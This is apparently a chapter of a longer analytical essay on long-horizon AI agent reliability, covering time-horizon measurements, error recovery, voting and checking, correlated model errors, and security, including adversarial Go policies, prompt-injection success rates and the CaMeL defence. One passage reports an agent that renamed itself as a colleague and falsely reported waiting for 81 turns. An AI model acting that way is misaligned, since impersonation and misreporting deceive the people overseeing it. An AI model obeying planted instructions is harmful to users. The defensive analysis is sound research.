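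An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do one day's work can't do two days' work as reliably by repeating itself. The model is p^N with N counting minutes instead of steps, so the chance of success depends only on the total time, however the task is divided.

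A single number then determines the whole curve. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a sixty-ninth. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number, but he didn't run a formal comparison.

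For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those results, the prediction was close enough given the noise. Newer models fit it less well.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's prediction | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 14.5 hours | About 1 hour | 0.07 |

The two GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Opus 4.6 figures are those reported in February 2026. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR staff member, gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours. Using that figure would raise the ratio only to about 0.09.

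Between the first and last of these three pairs, the 50% horizon grew at least twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold. This suggests that the two trends differ, although METR describes them as very similar and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. However, METR changed its set of tasks in between, and its estimates for long horizons are very uncertain.

### How mixed difficulty widens the gap

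Tasks that take people equally long aren't equally hard for an agent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Opus 4.6 was similarly uneven on 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. It solved 14 at least sometimes but only four reliably, according to the same post from METR's staff member.

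A mixture like this lowers the ratio even if Ord is right about every single task. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are of a kind on which its half-life is 100 hours, and the other half are of a kind on which its half-life is one hour. Averaged over both kinds, its success rate is

½ × 2^(−t/100) + ½ × 2^(−t)

The agent's average success rate falls to 80% at 44 minutes and to 50% at 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15 between the two times. It drops below 80% early because the agent soon starts failing the hard kind of task, then falls slowly because the agent still completes nearly all of the easy kind. Ord raises the same possibility in a footnote. If recent models have improved much faster on some kinds of task than on others, that could be why the ratio has fallen.

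Failures caused by differences in difficulty are better for the user than failures caused by chance, because they make the agent more like the steady agent described earlier. This helps little with unfamiliar tasks, where the 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon.

At higher levels of reliability, the estimated horizon depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. For a model with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, Ord's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while METR's curve, with β set to match the two figures for Opus 4.6, gives about nine seconds. Both numbers are calculated from the curves, not measured. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

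### What happens after the first mistake?

Ord takes the constant hazard as a sign that agents of the time weren't good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better over long tasks. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would have cut their success rate to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better at repairing their own errors. The higher rate may also be another effect of mixing, this time of more and less able people.

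*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines whether agents recover from their mistakes, using language models to find the mistakes in the agents' records. In 1,122 runs that contained a mistake, the agent solved the task only about 30% of the time. In 73% of the runs it kept acting without correcting the mistake, and in 39% its written reasoning never mentioned that anything was wrong.

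The study also counted 6,967 mistakes in total, about six times the number of first mistakes. Faulty reasoning and planning caused 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. So a typical bad run starts with a poor decision, which then leads to a series of wrong actions. As with self-conditioning in the adding task, a further mistake is much more likely after the first one. But the recovery rate is 30%, while p^N assumes it is zero.

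*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

One study examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it, which suggests that missing information is often not the problem. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A language model did the annotation, and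 the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes similar behaviour in long programming sessions, where agents reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had failed.

The risk of failure changes over time in different ways for different models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) plots this risk, the hazard rate, in a test of patience where a model has to keep choosing to wait instead of eating for about 20 simulated minutes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat. Qwen3-235B mostly failed in the first two or three minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B's hazard peaked early and again near the end. These are older or smaller models on an odd task, but a single hazard curve doesn't fit all three.

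### Recovery decides the long run

Wang and colleagues also set out a model with three states. A run is clean if it contains no error, contaminated if it contains one that hasn't yet done fatal damage, and failed if it is past saving. In each step, let

- a be the chance that a clean run becomes contaminated,
- r be the chance that a contaminated run becomes clean again,
- d be the chance that a contaminated run fails.

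The hazard rate eventually settles at roughly a × d ÷ (a + r + d). An agent that makes an error in 1% of clean steps (a = 0.01) and fails in 5% of contaminated ones (d = 0.05) shows how much r matters.

| Chance of recovery per step | Long-run hazard per step | Chance of not failing in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.19% | 38% |
| 45% | 0.10% | 61% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row. When it recovers well from them, it completes the task about as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors but never recovers. LeCun's conclusion holds only in the top row.

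The hazard in this model starts at zero, rises as runs pick up errors, and then levels off whether r is high or low. A constant hazard rate is therefore weaker evidence of poor recovery than Ord suggests, because an agent that keeps making and repairing errors would also have one.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* notes that METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery, and less to raw reasoning or skill with tools. Developers can also raise r from outside the agent, by voting and checking, but for some errors r is zero whatever developers do. For example, returning an agent to a saved state doesn't recover money it has paid to the wrong supplier, and Wang and colleagues warn that the restored agent may send the payment again.

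### How long are the horizons now?

METR first found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its measurements above 16 hours had become unreliable.

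The faster pace also shortens the wait for reliability. On Ord's model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is about three and a half years at the old rate and under two at the new one. The wait will be longer if the gap between the horizons is as wide as the figures for Opus 4.6 suggest.

The human times are the weakest part of these measurements. METR (2026) acknowledges that when it expanded its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. The upper limit of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

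In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made them 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

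Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested another assumption behind METR's curve, that multiplying the human time by ten always makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early progress was therefore easier than it looked on METR's chart. The assumption holds fairly well elsewhere, so this is no reason to dismiss the more recent doublings of the time horizon, which happened at longer task lengths.

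### Success on real work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how often agents succeed at the tasks that the company's researchers give them. An AI classifier judged each outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

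In November, OpenAI followed this with figures for tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates. Fitting METR's curve to these rates at the two task lengths gives rough time horizons.

| | Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
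|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a rate of 46% should have fallen to 21%. It fell only to 35%, which again suggests that some tasks are easy for their length and others are hard.

The implied horizons are crude because each row is calculated from only two numbers, and 80% lies well outside the range OpenAI measured. By these estimates, the 50% horizon at work doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's 50% horizon, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The mix of tasks changed over the period, and the figures don't distinguish the effect of that change from the effect of better models.

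### Does the benchmark exaggerate?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are far longer than those measured inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the figure in the table above, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and blames the way people build benchmarks, because tasks that a program can mark are tidier than most work.

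The figure of 133 overstates the gap between METR's tests and work at OpenAI. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours by converting models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities into time horizons; METR didn't measure it. The estimate is about as long as the best horizon METR measured in November at only 50% success. If the 80% horizon is between 0.07 and 0.25 of the 50% one, as in the pairs above, it would be roughly two to seven hours on METR's tests, or about 10 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's own comparison of matching models gives a ratio of 33.

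Even this smaller gap mixes several differences:

- METR times people who are new to a project, while the researchers who hand out tasks at OpenAI know theirs well. If a task takes an insider three hours and a newcomer nine, METR would count it as a nine-hour task. OpenAI's lengths are also estimates, and nobody timed a person on the same work.
- A researcher who steps in ends the run's chance of counting as unassisted, even if the agent would have got there alone.
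- METR checks that its tasks are well specified. Researchers can ask for things that are vague or that turn out to be impossible, and as agents improve they may ask for harder ones.

METR's own findings support Naam on the direction of the gap. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a program could score every task in the first set, and the training method behind much recent progress works best on such tasks.

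The workplace figures are better evidence of whether a system can be trusted with arbitrary tasks, since people chose the workplace tasks because they were useful, not because they were easy to grade. But these figures come from researchers at AI companies, who delegate a lot of programming and know unusually well what agents can do. The success rate in a law firm or a hospital could be higher or lower than their 46%.

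## Can unreliable steps be combined into a reliable result?

A system can complete a long task without being very accurate at each step if it does every step several times and takes the most common answer. The idea is much older than language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 published in 1956, John von Neumann showed that reliable machines can be built from unreliable parts.

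### Von Neumann's result

The basic part in one of von Neumann's designs has three inputs and outputs whichever signal at least two of them carry. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the part itself malfunctions with probability ε. Its output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the part that takes the vote malfunctions 1% of the time (ε) and each input is wrong 10% of the time (η), the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Voting on three such outputs reduces the error rate to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the part that takes the last vote may malfunction. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compares this problem to the question "Who will watch the watchman". If ε is above one in six, repeated voting pushes the error rate toward 50%, the same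 as a coin toss.

This design roughly triples the number of parts for each extra step in a calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need over 10^76 parts. Von Neumann's other design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 20,000 wires reduces the failure rate to less than one in a billion billion. Von Neumann considered this much duplication impractical with the technology of the time.

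Language models need far less redundancy, partly because ordinary software can count their votes almost perfectly. But the software must recognize when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays, which another model may have to compare. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding agents can never bring a system's failure rate below that of the component that combines their answers.

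### How many votes does a step need?

If a model is 90% accurate at each step and can't recover from mistakes, it has almost no chance of completing 100 steps. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts at each step quickly raises that chance, as long as the errors are independent.

| Votes per step | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 6% |
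| 5 | 99.1% | 42% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 97% |

Voting has to happen at each step. Running the whole task 11 times and comparing the final results would be useless, because only about one run in 38,000 would be correct.

A fixed number of votes is also wasteful, since the first few answers usually agree. It is better to keep collecting answers until one of them leads by k votes. If there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer, which has probability p on each vote, wins with probability

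1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 90% and a required lead of four, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 98%. This takes an average of five answers per step. If every step instead uses exactly five answers, the chance of completing all 100 is 42%.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves one disc at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and organised the work as follows:

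1. They split the task into single moves. Each call to the model received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call.
2. They put every move to a vote, and accepted an answer once it led all others by three.
3. They threw away suspect answers before counting. An answer was suspect if it ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format.

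The formula gives the required lead. The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000, so a single answer per move would have practically no chance of getting through the whole puzzle. A lead of two would succeed about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9%.

Increasing the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely. A task a thousand times longer therefore needs a lead of four instead of three, and about 1,333 times as many calls. The number of calls for s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the length of the task. If each call had to make m moves instead of one, a vote would be correct only if all m moves were, and the number of calls would grow exponentially with m.

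Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding long or badly formatted answers hardly changed the average accuracy, because there were few of them, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move took 18 votes. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from the bottom up, and on this move some answers treated disc 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disc and moved disc 13 onto it. Those wrong answers also gave different resulting positions, which split their vote.

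### Why the puzzle suits the method

The researchers put a known procedure for the Towers of Hanoi in the prompt: move the smallest disc one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. Each step therefore has only one right answer, which software can match character by character. The position fits on one line, so a call doesn't need a record of what happened earlier. The steps are also very similar, so the researchers could estimate the error rate from a sample before paying for the full run.

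Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test execution separately from what they call insight, which includes finding a strategy. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models vote on how to divide up a problem. This worked well for multiplying five- and six-digit numbers, but that task has a standard method and one right answer. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps.

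Most long workplace tasks are harder to split into separate steps. For example, nobody can list the steps of organising a conference in advance, and many of them depend on decisions made days earlier. Voting on the steps also can't correct a bad plan or policy, which was the fault in most of the failed multi-agent runs described earlier.

### When every voter makes the same mistake

The arithmetic so far assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that every voter gets the same 2% of steps wrong, and each is right 90% of the time on the rest. The chance of completing 100 steps is then 6% with five votes per step and 13% with eleven. More votes can't raise it above 0.98^100, which is about 13%.

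An average accuracy of 90% doesn't show how much voting will help. Voting makes a model very reliable if it has a 10% chance of error on every step, like the erratic agent described earlier, but does nothing if the model always fails on the same 10% of steps, like the steady agent. Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model has a 40% chance of the right answer on some step and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, a majority vote of eleven attempts is right only 25% of the time.

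Relying on repeated answers from one model is therefore risky, and using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

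*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote scored lower, since weaker models can also outvote a strong one.

Voting can't select an answer that no model gave, so it is limited by how often every model fails. Chen (2026) measured this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of one set of maths problems (only 17 problems), and all 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed on the same 7.9% (only five). The result for science questions is more revealing because real work rarely comes with a list of options. With multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each of the 79 questions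 correctly, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on ten of them.

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions on which at least 36 of 37 models agreed on the same "wrong" answer, and traced such agreement to flawed questions. But agents also fail together on longer tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%. Each agent therefore failed on at least 90% of the missions that the other failed.

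A large panel may therefore be worth only a few independent votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that answer questions about images are worth fewer than three.

### Voting can still help

Different people also make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. On 429 of them, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

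They then tried every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures. Voting was useful, but far less effective than in the simple arithmetic, where failures are independent and the average would have been below one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which covers 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed.

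Developers can also choose models whose errors differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100 questions, was on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, but on that benchmark the groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right. This can still be worthwhile, because a split vote shows the user that something may be wrong, while a shared error does not.

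### Checking instead of voting

Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, while checking requires only one right answer among the attempts and a way to recognise it. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and tries again whenever a check fails. If the check catches 95% of errors and never rejects a right answer, the system gets all 100 steps of a task right 57% of the time, averaging 1.1 attempts per step. This again assumes independence, since an error that the check always misses will get through however often the system tries.

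Programmers usually check software with tests, which run a program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. Tests catch frequent failures but easily miss rare ones. Every program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had first passed 200 tests, but a program that fails on 387 inputs in a million has about a 93% chance of passing all 200.

A second model can review work that has no tests, but it may share the first model's errors. If each model is wrong with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

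p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured correlations between models' errors in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by having 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models are each wrong on 10% of claims, they are both wrong on 4.2% of claims if they are from the same family and 3.3% if they are not, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

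Choosing an accurate reviewer matters more than choosing one from another model family. Two models that are each wrong on 2% of claims are both wrong on only about 1%, even if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A weak reviewer can also reject correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers serve as the answer key, models less accurate than that model score too high and more accurate ones score too low.

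Some checks can catch errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, but a model that consistently gets the order backwards passes the check.

Machine-checked proof is the strictest method. The system writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Barring a bug, the checker rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many failed attempts came before or how many models shared a misconception. The remaining risk is that the proof establishes the wrong statement. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a proof that a sorting program's output is in ascending order, because that statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

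### What counts as correct?

All these checks compare the work with a specification, a statement of what counts as correct. For tests, the specification is a set of examples, and for a proof, it is a formal statement. A reviewing model has only the request and its own interpretation of it. If the request is ambiguous, the worker and the reviewer may misread it in the same way. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures in their experiment to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

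A result can also be wrong when every component did its job. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. Checking that the model summarised the document accurately wouldn't reveal the problem. A check can catch it only if someone has specified that the procedure must be current. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a contract for the task at the start and having independent judges examine evidence that the agents ignored.

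Many tasks don't have a complete specification:

- The client may know what is wanted without having said it, as with the step-free access in the conference example. If no model thinks of it, neither voting nor review will supply it.
- The answer may not be available until later, as with a forecast or a decision to hire someone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
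- People may disagree about what a good result is, as they do about which research to fund or whether an essay is any good. A vote then measures which view is most common among the models.

### Which parts of an arbitrary task can redundancy cover?

Redundancy works best on the parts of a task that divide into small steps with definite answers. In the conference example, these include adding up the budget, comparing invoices with quotations and checking that no speaker is scheduled in two rooms at once. Voting can remove most of the random mistakes, and a program can check some of the results directly. Redundancy can also help before an irreversible action. For example, several models can examine a contract before anyone signs it, provided that they only make recommendations.

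Redundancy helps much less with interpreting the request, choosing the plan or deciding what is worth doing. Repeated attempts may produce useful alternatives, but someone still has to choose between them, and agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right. These tasks require better judgement or more information, which the system can often get by asking the client.

When a failure could cause grave harm, errors that get past every voter and every check would have to be rare enough to meet the strictest limit in the reliability clause proposed earlier. Machine-checked proof might make them that rare where a formal statement captures everything that matters. For most other work, nobody could run enough trials to find out whether such errors are rare enough.

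## Why does general competence include security engineering?

Voting and checking mostly deal with accidental failures, but people also cause failures deliberately. Fraudsters send fake invoices, job applicants invent qualifications, and thieves look for a way into a company's network. Security engineering is the discipline of building systems that stay dependable when someone is trying to make them fail. For example, a bank requires two people to approve a large transfer, so that deceiving or bribing one clerk isn't enough to get it through.

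Under a task-based definition, a generally intelligent AI system has to stay competent when others try to make it fail, and the tasks people give it will include building secure systems. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) similarly divide research on AI agents into the security of the agents themselves and the use of agents in security work. They expect progress in each to affect the other, since more capable agents are better at spotting threats but can also do more damage in an attack.

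The reliability clause proposed earlier requires correct work "under ordinary working conditions". In most office jobs, those conditions include occasional attempts at fraud, such as scam emails, so a generally intelligent system must cope with attackers.

### How attackers change the arithmetic

A defender has to close every opening, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 30 openings, and its builders close each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they have closed them all is

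0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

so there is about a one-in-four chance that an attacker has a way in. To be 99% sure of closing all 30, the builders would have to close each with probability 0.9997.

Repetition also favours the attacker. If an attack works once in 100 tries, the chance that it works at least once in 200 independent tries is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

To keep that chance below 1%, the defender would need an attack to work less than once in about 20,000 tries. That chance is the attacker's pass@k, since the attacker needs only one success in k tries.

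An average success rate is therefore weak evidence of security. It weights tasks by how often they come up, but an attacker picks the ones the agent gets wrong. Suppose an agent mishandles one invoice in 10,000 and a firm receives 2,000 invoices a month. By chance alone, the agent would mishandle one about every five months. A fraudster who discovers which kind of invoice causes the error can send only that kind. The steady agent described earlier had the advantage that its user could learn which tasks it fails, but an attacker can learn this too. An agent that copes with random disturbances, such as failed tools, may also not cope with one that an attacker has chosen.

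### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than people do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponents won more than 97% of their games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Yet they were so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat them. They usually won because KataGo misjudged groups of stones that form a ring. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it too.

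Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **More practice on the weak spot.** KataGo's developer had started some of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent. But a new opponent, trained with 6% as much computing power as the program, found a different weakness and won 91% of its games. Another still exploited ring-shaped groups and won 56%, even when the program searched very far ahead.
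- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the opponents it had trained against. A fresh opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81%.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The new program also lost to attacks with ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself.

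These defences helped, but none withstood opponents trained specifically to beat it. Attacks generally worked less well when the program had more time to search, and beating the program from the nine rounds took more computing power as its search got longer.

Go programs should be unusually easy to defend, because they are much better than people on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing safely doesn't conflict with playing well. But the researchers could query the program's neural network as often as they liked, which a company can prevent when it runs a model on its own computers. The results also date from 2024. Even so, they show that security, unlike consistency, doesn't come automatically with enough ordinary skill, since a program that beats practically every ordinary opponent can still lose nearly every game to one built to defeat it.

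### Instructions planted in the material

The main attack on AI agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. An agent that reads web pages or email regularly takes in text written by strangers. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same form, and may mistake one for the other. Xu and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

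Testers measure resistance by the share of attacks that succeed. The figures below show how much that share grows when attackers try repeatedly. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat gives the figures for Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The last column shows the share expected from the one-try figure if tries were independent.

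| Model | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

Real attacks clearly aren't independent. Some situations seem to resist repeated attacks, so repetition helps less than the simple formula predicts. Repetition still made attackers about 13 times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.5. Safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 tries against Opus 4.6 only to 57.1%.

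Those models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are far more resistant. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gives the following attack success rates without safeguards, for models that reason at length before acting:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% |
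| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% |

Resistance doesn't simply increase with general ability. Sonnet 5, from a smaller line of models, did best, while the very capable Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the earlier arithmetic for clean trials, this supports the claim that attacks succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

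Failure rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment but did poorly when controlling a screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The higher rates are the relevant ones for an agent meant to do arbitrary tasks, because it needs tools and outside content.

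Whether a 2% attack success rate is good enough depends on how common attacks are. If 1 task in 20 contained an attack, 2% would just meet the reliability clause's limit of 1 in 1,000 for serious failures. But attackers who find a method that works will use it more often, so a system can meet the limit one month and miss it the next without changing.

### Defence by design

Most of these improvements come from training models to ignore planted instructions and from adding filters to catch them. Neither method guarantees protection against the next attack. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

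Another approach is to build the system so that a deceived model can't do much harm. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, does this by keeping trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, which would work as follows if a client asked for the cheapest of three conference halls and a message to its manager:

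1. A "privileged" model sees only the client's request. It writes the plan: read the three quotations, extract each price and contact address, pick the lowest price and send the message.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the quotations and returns the prices and addresses. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It tracks where every piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each use of a tool. One rule might be that the guest list can go only to addresses the client has approved.

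Instructions planted in one quotation may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can't add a step to the plan. It could still return a false address, so the interpreter must track where the address came from. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with planted instructions, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as "comparable" to performance without the defence.

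CaMeL probably reduces task completion more for open-ended work, because it needs a plan before it reads the untrusted material and many tasks can't be planned that way. If a client says "sort out whatever the hall's manager is asking for", the instructions are in the manager's email. The system must let that email influence the plan, ask the client to approve each new step, or leave the task undone. Someone also has to write rules that are strict enough to stop harmful actions without blocking legitimate work.

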